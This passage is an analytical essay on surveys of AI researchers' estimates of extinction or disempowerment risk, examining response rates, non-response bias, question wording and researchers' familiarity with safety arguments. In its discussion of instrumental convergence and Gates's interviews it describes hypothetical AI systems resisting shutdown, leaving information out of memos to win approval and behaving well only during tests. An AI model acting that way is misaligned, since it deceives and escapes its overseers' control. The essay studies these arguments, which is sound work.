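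The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. It then e-mailed a random 99,516 of them in June and July 2024, without offering payment. This population is broader than ESPAI's and includes scientists who use AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study the technology. The team analysed replies from 4,260 people, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations.

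One question left a blank space for the answer: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories and gave each answer up to three of them. These are the four most common categories and those closest to the risk claim:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
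| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The figure for existential risk is small partly because the team divided the answers so finely. One respondent feared that humans would eventually be disempowered as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what ESPAI asks about, and the team filed this under "disempowerment". It filed another answer, that general AI is approaching before we are ready in terms of safety, under "safety". The five related categories add up to 12.0%, though the true total is lower if some answers fell into more than one. But merging categories also raises the figures for other worries. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

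Most of the respondents were also optimistic. Some 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought that the risks outweigh the benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to view AI as a "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. Their own data make this doubtful, because 51% of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term, so it's unclear what the 51% had in mind, but many of them presumably meant something more than a normal technology.

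### Why both results can be true

People can consider an outcome quite likely without ranking it first among their worries, and ESPAI's respondents illustrate this. In the 2024 round, they also rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI systems with badly set goals. If Grace had asked this sample to name a single greatest worry, far more respondents would probably have named false information than extinction, although half had put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

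By a rough calculation, at least 39% of researchers give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance but don't name anything of that kind as their main worry. This assumes that both surveys describe the same population, and subtracts the at most 12% who name such a worry from the 51% who give at least that chance.

This may be partly because ESPAI's general question has no time limit, so a young researcher could think of disempowerment as a problem for the next century and deepfakes as a problem now. Some worries about misuse may also be worries about catastrophe, since a person who wrote "malicious use" could have been thinking of an engineered virus.

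The comparison still gives sceptics some support. We might expect someone who took a 10% chance of everyone's death seriously to mention it when asked what worries them most. Few respondents did, which suggests that many gave their percentages without much conviction.

ESPAI is therefore good evidence that many published AI researchers do not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe, but poor evidence that it preoccupies them. The UCL survey is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first and that the field is not consumed by fear of it. It cannot show how many researchers reject the risk claim, because the team never asked about that. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the UCL team, says "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, since researchers can be concerned about extinction without putting it first. Further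 down, the article says more carefully that the answers are useful for describing current perceptions of risk, not for predicting anything.

To use the UCL result in Bayes' rule, an analyst has to estimate how many researchers would name extinction first if the risk claim were true. If the danger were real but decades away, most of them might still name misinformation or jobs first. Then the low count would have a likelihood ratio only a little below 1.

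### Who did not reply

Supporters of each survey have criticised the other's response rate, and the UCL survey even has two rates in circulation. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, while Grace gives 4%. Both are correct, because they count people at different stages:

| Stage of the UCL survey | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
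| Entered the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The 2023 ESPAI response rate of 15% counts everyone who entered any answer. 14% reached the last question, so the fairest comparison is 14% with 5.3%. In 2024, ESPAI's response rate was 10% for all responses and 8% for those the team analysed. Grace objects that the UCL team seems to have excluded about 20% of its completed surveys. The UCL paper explains that the team kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, and ESPAI also removed 23% of its responses in 2024.

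All of these rates are low, though not unusual. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. A low rate does harm only if the people who ignore the invitation differ in opinion from the people who accept it. That distortion is non-response bias, and its size can be worked out for any assumed difference. Let s be the share of respondents who hold an opinion, and let k be how many times likelier people with that opinion are to reply than people without it. Then

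true share = s / [s + k(1 − s)]

In ESPAI, 51% gave at least 10%. If such people were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be 34%. It would be 26% if they were three times as likely and 9% if they were ten times as likely. A fairly modest response bias would therefore mean that fewer than half of all authors at these venues think this way, but only a very strong bias would make the group negligible.

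Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is small. Most people can't tell from the invitation that the survey will mention extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and people who resented questions about catastrophe would surely have left when they saw them. Even if the missing people at each stage had all been the least concerned, the medians would have stayed at 5%. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of affiliations and logos, including Oxford University and MIRI, and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, though she admits this was not a careful experiment.

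She also concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more eager to take part, but at most 10.3% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The 2023 median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject.

Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so including them in proportion to their numbers might have made the sample slightly more worried.

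Some people do refuse because of their opinions, as Hubert Dreyfus did when Müller and Bostrom surveyed him. In 2024 Grace's team gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded. Only 12 did so, and two of them said one of their motives was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely campaigns to slow AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". People with these motives are probably less worried about extinction than their colleagues, so their absence would raise ESPAI's numbers. Grace thinks that few people refuse for such reasons.

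This evidence makes a ten-fold difference in willingness to reply very unlikely, but a two-fold difference is still possible. Grace suggests paying some invited people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently, which would measure the bias more directly than arguing about the wording of an e-mail. The UCL team acknowledges that its respondents probably selected themselves to some degree, but reports no attempt to measure the effect.

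### Guesses about an unclear outcome

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how ESPAI frames its questions. It linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources and has increasingly turned to existential threats from AI. Critics quoted there say that speculative scenarios distract people from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms AI already causes. Other critics say that nobody, expert or not, has a technical basis for assigning probabilities to such scenarios.

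Grace replies that policymakers have to guess in any case, the same reason she gives for asking researchers at all. She also told *New Scientist* that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more telling than the percentage, and the Washington Examiner reprints her remarks in *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the survey should not exist, but it is less convincing as a response to the concern that a percentage can hide how little a respondent knows. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, one group said that far too little is known to give an estimate. ESPAI respondents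 can skip questions, but hardly any do, and someone with no idea may enter 5% or 10% just to get to the next page.

Grace largely agrees with the critics that the outcome is vague. She widened the questions beyond extinction to include every scenario that would amount to the end of humanity, even if some people survived. As a result, nobody knows how much of a respondent's 10% refers to literal extinction. Some write-in answers mentioned other disasters, and Grace suspects that extinction accounts for a small part of the total. She warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead people. The wider wording is an advantage for the risk claim, because that claim also covers a permanent loss of control.

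O'Donovan and colleagues' complaint that probabilities mask diversity applies more to the headline median than to the survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report that 68.3% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all respondents were optimistic but saw a real chance of disaster. A question about whether benefits outweigh risks would show only that these people were favourable to AI.

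### Percentages and "1 in X"

Some respondents may say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers between 0 and 100, and few people have practice in telling one chance in a thousand from one in a million. Grace discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues that seems to show the problem. They gave a group of respondents the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given as percentages. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

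Grace has four replies. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many ESPAI respondents gave 10%, 25% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were attempts to express minuscule chances. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. And if thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates so much, we would expect people who had thought more about advanced AI to give lower numbers, but they don't.

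The reply about whole numbers is persuasive only for people who have a tiny probability clearly in mind. Others have just a vague sense that something is possible but unlikely, which they might express as 5% in one format and as one in a million in another. The lightning example may also have pulled the answers down by suggesting what size of number to write. Grace is right that the "1 in X" answers are no more likely than the percentages to be people's real opinions. Her team could settle part of the question by giving the two formats to random halves of its next sample of AI researchers, with and without the examples.

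AI researchers' forecasts in ESPAI depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Asking about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks made an even larger difference. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. In the 2024 round, the dates were 2098 and 2042.

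Given shifts this large, no single percentage from such a survey deserves much weight. The broader result is more reliable, because all four of the 2023 questions about extremely bad outcomes had medians of 5% or 10%. But all four asked for percentages, so their agreement doesn't address the "1 in X" objection.

### AAAI, Pew and other surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues describe AAAI's 2025 survey of 475 members, in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. In the same survey, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing general intelligence directly. The answers about scaling concern how such machines might arise and, like the dates in Etzioni's poll, do not show how dangerous they would be.

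In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, while 17% of the public did. Both groups wanted more regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, in which Bao and colleagues found that 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

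### The survey behind a November 2026 headline

On 7 November 2026 the website Digital Journal reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The article, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), very probably describes a poll by the online publication Cybernews, since the topic, timing and figures match. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. When asked about the pace of frontier development, 39.2% wanted it slower, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

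These percentages fit 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102. "More than half" therefore means 56 people, and those who favoured "stopping" had chosen a temporary pause. Even if the 102 respondents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. Playtech doesn't report how many people were invited or the response rate, so readers cannot estimate non-response bias.

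Opinion may well have changed by the autumn of 2026, but the ESPAI, UCL and Cybernews surveys can't show by how much, because their questions differed. In December 2024, 34% of ESPAI respondents said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed more slowly, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a faster one. In mid-2024, the UCL team asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and four in ten researchers said no while 29% said yes (Tech Brew, 2025). Someone who opposes the fastest possible development could still be content with the present speed. Cybernews asked only about frontier models.

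The Cybernews poll is more useful as a small replication of the contrast between ESPAI and UCL, because it found both results in a single sample. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. Yet when they had to name the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and only 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. That is still several times the share who brought up such fears in the UCL survey. The samples and dates differ, but part of the gap is probably because Cybernews used a few broad categories and the UCL team used 51 narrow ones.

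### Checking a headline figure

1. Read the question word for word. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of MIRI, who described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

2. Find out which event a percentage refers to. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI could kill all humans and, shortly afterwards, a 10% estimate from more than 270 experts. The experts were judging the chance of over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, if nobody introduces more safeguards.

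3. Separate probabilities from rankings and from policy preferences. A low rank for extinction is compatible with a high probability, and a wish for slower development can come from worries about jobs.

4. Check whether the figure is a mean or a median. IFLScience called ESPAI's 5% for 2023 the mean, when it was the median. In 2024 the two differed by more than eight percentage points.

5. Ask who received an invitation, how many replied and at which stage somebody counted them. Then use the formula for non-response bias to see how large a difference in willingness to reply would overturn the claim.

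6. Look up when people answered. AI Impacts published the latest ESPAI round in 2026, and the UCL team's paper dates from the same year, although the press had reported some of its results in 2025. The respondents to both surveys answered in 2024 and could not react to any system released since.

7. Look for the whole distribution, especially when a report starts with its most extreme respondents. Omni singles out three mathematics professors at one Swedish university who put the risk at 60–80%, in a poll where others called it low.

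8. Before accepting that opinion has changed, check that the wording and the population stayed the same, and compare the change with the differences between wordings within a single year.

9. Trace the number back to whoever collected it, and compare the answer options with the headline's verbs. In the Cybernews poll, a temporary pause became "stopping".

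## Separating considered doubt from lack of attention

One researcher may be unconcerned about an AI catastrophe because she has studied the arguments and found a flaw in them. Another may be unconcerned because he has spent his career on medical imaging and never thought about the matter. Most surveys would record the same answer for both. Her doubt is much better evidence against the risk claim because it depends on whether the arguments work, whereas he would probably be just as unconcerned if they were sound.

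Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that researchers who have examined the risk claim end up unconcerned 30% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Those who have not examined it are unconcerned 95% of the time in either case. An analyst who starts at 20% now meets an unconcerned researcher and doesn't know whether he has examined the claim. If a share q of all researchers have done so, then

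likelihood ratio = [0.3q + 0.95(1 − q)] / [0.8q + 0.95(1 − q)]

| Share who have examined the claim (q) | Likelihood ratio of one researcher's indifference | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.89 | 18.2% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 15.2% |
| 80% | 0.52 | 11.5% |
| 100% | 0.38 | 8.6% |

Researchers' indifference deserves a little weight even when they haven't examined the question. If AI did endanger everyone, some warning signs might turn up in ordinary work, and a researcher could notice them without having read anything about AI risk.

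The analyst can learn more by asking researchers how familiar they are with the arguments, asking for their reasons, and checking whether those reasons address the arguments. For example, the usual case for the risk claim includes instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Someone who replies that we can turn off a misbehaving system has not addressed this argument, because it implies that the system would try to stop us. The reply that designers will catch such behaviour in testing does address it, whether or not the reply is correct. Someone who says that corporations misusing AI are a bigger problem has ranked two worries without giving a reason to reject either.

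### Field's survey

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew the ideas behind the risk claim. ("P(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He e-mailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He also wrote to around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from that programme.

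Respondents rated their knowledge of four AI safety concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little (the remainder) | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
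|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The abstract of Field's paper misreports the third row, stating that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In fact, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% knew a little about it or more, and an unreported number of others had heard the name. Even so, most respondents were largely unfamiliar with an idea that safety researchers consider basic.

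Field also asked how far respondents agreed with nine statements, most of them based on objections AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The answers formed two clusters, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (37% of respondents) also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (43%) and that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly (35%). They wanted general AI sooner and knew less about AI safety. In the other cluster, people who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control (51%) also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%).

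The beliefs in each cluster tend to go together, but many people hold beliefs from both. If 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think people overstate those risks, then at least 20% think both. A researcher can believe without contradiction that a danger deserves attention and that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who were familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who were less familiar. That 29% are valuable to an analyst because they knew the argument and still rejected its conclusion, but there are only about seven of them.

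### Does unfamiliarity cause the doubt?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. In his conclusion, he describes unfamiliarity as "strongly correlated" with lower estimates of the risk. But the correlation he reports between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated is weak, at −0.23. That knowledge accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.05 and −0.40.

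The causation could also run the other way. People who worry about AI catastrophe have more reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary. A person's job can account for both the knowledge and the worry, too. Safety researchers use these terms at work, and most were presumably concerned before they took the job.

Field's sample contained few safety researchers, but they had a large effect on the results. The average ratings he reports for them fit a group of seven people. Their average on the statement about turning AIs off was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is possible for seven people only if none of them agreed. The figures of 15% and 41% fit 4 people out of 26 and 35 out of 85. Given their job, all seven safety researchers were probably among the 26. If so, 4 of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. That is still only about half of 41%, but in groups this small, a gap of that size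 would appear by chance roughly one time in ten.

The seven probably affect the correlation as well. By a rough calculation, if they know instrumental convergence well, the difference between them and everyone else would alone produce a correlation of about −0.14. More than half of the reported figure could therefore come from seven people, most of whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship.

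Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and that dividing respondents by occupation only partly corrects for this. A better test of his causal claim is to teach the arguments to a random half of a group and see whether their opinions change. He found no clear effect in his own small experiment with short readings. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers have not studied the case for the risk claim, but poor evidence that studying it would persuade them.

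### What an unconsidered 5% is worth

ESPAI, the much larger AI Impacts survey, provides a second way to compare researchers who have and haven't thought about the subject. In 2023 it included a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five possible answers, which Grace lists with examples, ranged from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") and "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times) to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in the topic. Among those who chose one of the two lowest answers, the median probability given for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

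Grace's comparison is strong evidence against non-response bias. Excluding everyone with more than a slight interest in the topic does not change the median, and people who can't remember thinking about a topic are unlikely to have answered a long questionnaire because of their interest in it.

This is compatible with Field's finding that people who know more about safety are more concerned, because a correlation as weak as his could easily leave a median unchanged, especially when most people answer in round numbers. The two surveys also measured different things. A researcher may have thought about superhuman machines for years without learning the term "scalable oversight". Field also asked whether risks are overstated, and the answer depends on how large a risk the respondent thinks other people are claiming.

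The reply also makes the 5% harder to use as evidence for the risk claim. If we discount the indifference of researchers who have never examined the arguments, we should discount their concern too. A respondent who had barely considered the subject before the survey may have chosen 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely but possible". Others may have repeated what they had read. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 survey followed the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety, so even an inattentive researcher had probably come across the idea of extinction. They also caution that respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's future.

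A researcher's estimate of 5% still has some value even if it is a quick guess. It could draw on everyday experience of how AI systems fail and how well their makers understand them, which a layperson's guess could not.

Researchers can also voice strong concern about AI without having examined it carefully. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports on an Atlantic article by Alex Reisner, who attended NeurIPS in San Diego. He found that many people there talked in grand terms about the risks of general AI while overlooking the technology's mundane drawbacks. Futurism asks whether they were seriously considering AI's risks or fantasising about science-fiction scenarios. Reisner's impressions of one conference don't establish how common this is, but an analyst should ask worried researchers the same questions as calm ones.

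### Asking researchers for their reasons

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, put the arguments to AI researchers and recorded their replies. Gates's *Interviews* covers 97 conversations, 92 with people selected at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and five with people others had recommended. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. In the invitation, Gates offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI, but did not mention AI safety. Gates said in a comment on LessWrong that the response rate was very low and that this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

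Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI that runs a company. They first considered whether highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and whether this would be dangerous. Gates then introduced instrumental convergence without naming it. The researchers considered an AI that notices its plans fail whenever people shut it down, or that it needs human approval and can get that approval more easily by leaving information out of a memo. Gates asked whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited.

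For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers said at some point that it was valid. But many also raised objections, and at least 18 called the first argument both valid and invalid during the same conversation. They seem to have been forming a view as they talked. When Gates wrote to the interviewees five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who replied said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A single conversation would be unlikely to do this to people who had already thought the question through.

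About three quarters of the researchers had heard of "AI safety", but only 41% had heard of "AI alignment". Of the 55 who accepted the first argument, 30 had not heard of alignment. By a rough calculation, slightly more than half of those who didn't know the term accepted the argument, compared with slightly more than 60% of those who did. So knowing the term made only a modest difference, and many researchers who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument once someone explained it.

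These were the commonest reasons for rejecting the first argument:

- Researchers will solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans are badly aligned with one another too, which limits how bad the problem can be.
- Companies will test systems and fix faults before releasing them.
- Designers will not choose an objective that causes the problem.
- AI systems don't need to be perfectly aligned.

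Researchers who rejected the second argument mostly said that designers would avoid creating such incentives, or that humans or other AI systems would provide oversight. Seventeen people considered misuse a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

Most of these objections engage at least partly with the argument. The reply about testing, for example, is a prediction that companies will find dangerous behaviour before it does permanent harm. A proponent of the risk claim would respond that a system with a reason to avoid being shut down also has a reason to behave well during tests. The researcher could then explain why tests would still work, and the two would have reached a real disagreement. The objection about human misalignment is weaker unless the researcher adds a reason to think that AI systems would remain about as powerful as individual people,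 because people's limited power helps keep their bad intentions in check.

The first objection is harder to classify. Someone who expects researchers to solve the problem along the way is rejecting the risk claim if they think ordinary product development would produce a solution, but accepting it if they think the solution would take a large effort directed at safety. An interviewer would have to ask which of these they expect.

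These numbers may be unreliable. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, knew who had said what, and did not have every decision checked. Gates also skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed unlikely to be interested. And some interviewees may have agreed that an argument was valid to be polite to the interviewer explaining it. The list of objections is more useful than the percentages because it shows that many AI researchers can produce relevant reasons for doubt within minutes. It doesn't show whether they were already unworried for those reasons or thought of them during the interview.

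### Relying on what colleagues seem to think

Some researchers who have never examined the risk claim may assume that their colleagues have. David Krueger describes doing this in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 essay for New Scientist. Before the deep-learning revolution of 2012, he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical.

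Krueger explains that by 2012, after several rounds of hype had led to disappointment, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the old worries again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their fears as science fiction. In his experience, AI researchers are often themselves ignorant of the arguments.

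If he is right, researchers would have been indifferent whether or not the risk claim was true, and the likelihood ratio of their indifference is close to 1. But he is only one researcher, and he accepts that the danger is serious. A sceptic could argue that researchers narrowed their ambitions because they had watched several confident predictions of human-level AI fail and had learned how hard it is to build. Their calm would then have been partly considered, even if they had never read a paper about power-seeking machines. This history gives more reason to doubt that human-level AI was near than to doubt that it would be dangerous.

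Whether researchers misjudge one another is easier to test. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, they asked for opinions on disputed questions and for predictions of how many others in the field would agree. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that criterion. Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented.

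| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on performance on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from related sciences | 82% | 53% |

Respondents thought enthusiasm for scaling was almost three times as common as it was. Those who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, at 20.9 percentage points, though it was not much larger than other respondents'. Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers get a distorted view of the field's opinions from social media and from talking to people like themselves. They point out that someone early in their career may avoid an important topic because they wrongly believe the community doesn't value it.

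This could have kept a field quiet about catastrophic risk while many of its members privately took it seriously. In the survey, 36% of those who took a side agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents said they would have agreed with milder wording. Others objected that people, not AI systems, make the decisions when they choose the data and design the system.

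Respondents were, however, fairly accurate about their colleagues' views on general AI itself. In the survey, 58% agreed that understanding its potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents predicted a similar split. By 2022, NLP researchers knew that their field was divided on the subject. Misjudging colleagues may still help explain their silence in earlier years, but Michael and colleagues' data can't confirm that.

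### Whether the theory is worth learning

Sceptics have a good reply to criticism based on AI researchers' unfamiliarity with AI risk arguments. Nobody can study every theory before rejecting it. A physicist who receives plans for a perpetual-motion machine can reject them without finding the specific flaw, because conservation of energy rules out every such design. Her opinion of the machine is worth more than the inventor's, even if she doesn't know his terminology. If AI researchers skip the literature on instrumental convergence because they can see that it rests on a mistaken picture of how AI works, their unfamiliarity with it results from their expertise.

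Field's results give this reply some support. His respondents also rated their knowledge of ordinary machine learning concepts, and 43% had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard of it. The term means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which is roughly what many of these people do in their jobs. Not knowing a term is therefore weak evidence of not knowing the idea. The same applies to safety, where 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although most had little or no familiarity with the term for that argument.

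But these examples also limit the reply. If researchers can hold the idea without knowing its name, then not knowing the name doesn't show that they have judged the idea worthless. The physicist can say at once which principle the machine would violate. An AI researcher who claims the same standing should be able to give a general reason why the arguments fail, even without having read them in detail.

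Some researchers give reasons for their doubt. One of Field's respondents wrote that current language models are not agents and have no motivations of their own. Another thought neural techniques could never produce general AI. If true, the first reason would answer fears about today's language models, but not about later systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals. The second would remove the danger from neural networks, but not from other methods that might produce general AI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* objects more generally that the field is far from a consensus that superintelligence is possible. It adds that there are many forms of intelligence, and that performance on a set of tasks cannot fully capture them.

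IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* responds to a similar argument by the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. By that reasoning, the article replies, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either, because chimpanzees do better on one dimension, short-term memory. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. This reply rebuts the point about definitions, because a machine could take control without being better than people at everything, but it doesn't rebut specific grounds for thinking that such a machine is impossible.

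Some doubters have clearly paid attention, as Pat Hayes's answer about the formal theories showed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American that ESPAI's question about extinction inherently promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He was criticizing the survey, which is not a reason to reject the risk claim, but it would be silly to classify him as never having considered the matter.

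A better test than vocabulary would be to ask researchers to explain the case for the risk claim in terms its supporters would accept, and then say where it goes wrong. Someone who could do both would have considered doubts even if they had never heard of scalable oversight. Field and Gates each ran part of this test, but neither ran all of it on a large random sample.

Until somebody does, an analyst has to guess the share q in the formula at the start of this section. If she uses the share of Field's respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, q is about 20%, and meeting an indifferent researcher lowers her estimate from 20% to about 18%. If she uses the share who knew the alignment problem equally well, q is nearly 50% and her estimate falls to about 15%. A sceptic who believes nearly all researchers have seen enough of the theory to judge it well would set q close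 to 100% and end near 9%. Gates's interviews are evidence that q is lower, since more than half of the interviewees found merit in arguments that many of them were hearing for the first time.

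## Checking for selection, incentives and shared sources

A researcher who has studied the case for AI risk can still be an unreliable guide to it. She may have chosen her job because of what she already believed, or her income may depend on what other people believe. She may also have picked up her opinion from the same few people as everyone around her. Sceptics and people who worry about AI usually make these points about each other, so an analyst has to check both groups.

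### Selection into AI and into safety research

People who think AI could kill everyone have a reason not to build it, and few people go into AI safety research unless they already think AI is dangerous. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the opinion being measured in a group is part of why people joined it.

Let p be the share of students who find the risk claim probable, and let k be how many times likelier they are than other students to enter a field. Then

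share in the field = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of students find the claim probable. If these students are half as likely as the others to take a job developing AI, 18% of developers will find the claim probable. If they are twenty times as likely as the others to go into safety research, 90% of safety researchers will. The two fields will then disagree sharply, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new.

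Selection seems to affect AI researchers' hopes more than their fears. O'Donovan and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the British public expected no positive impact. People who see no good in AI are unlikely to make a career of it, though researchers may also know more about its uses. But when both groups picked possible harms from a list, their top three were the same: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

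Temperament may matter too. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between AI's optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed". If he is right, a field that attracts cheerful people will seem calm about AI risk whatever the evidence.

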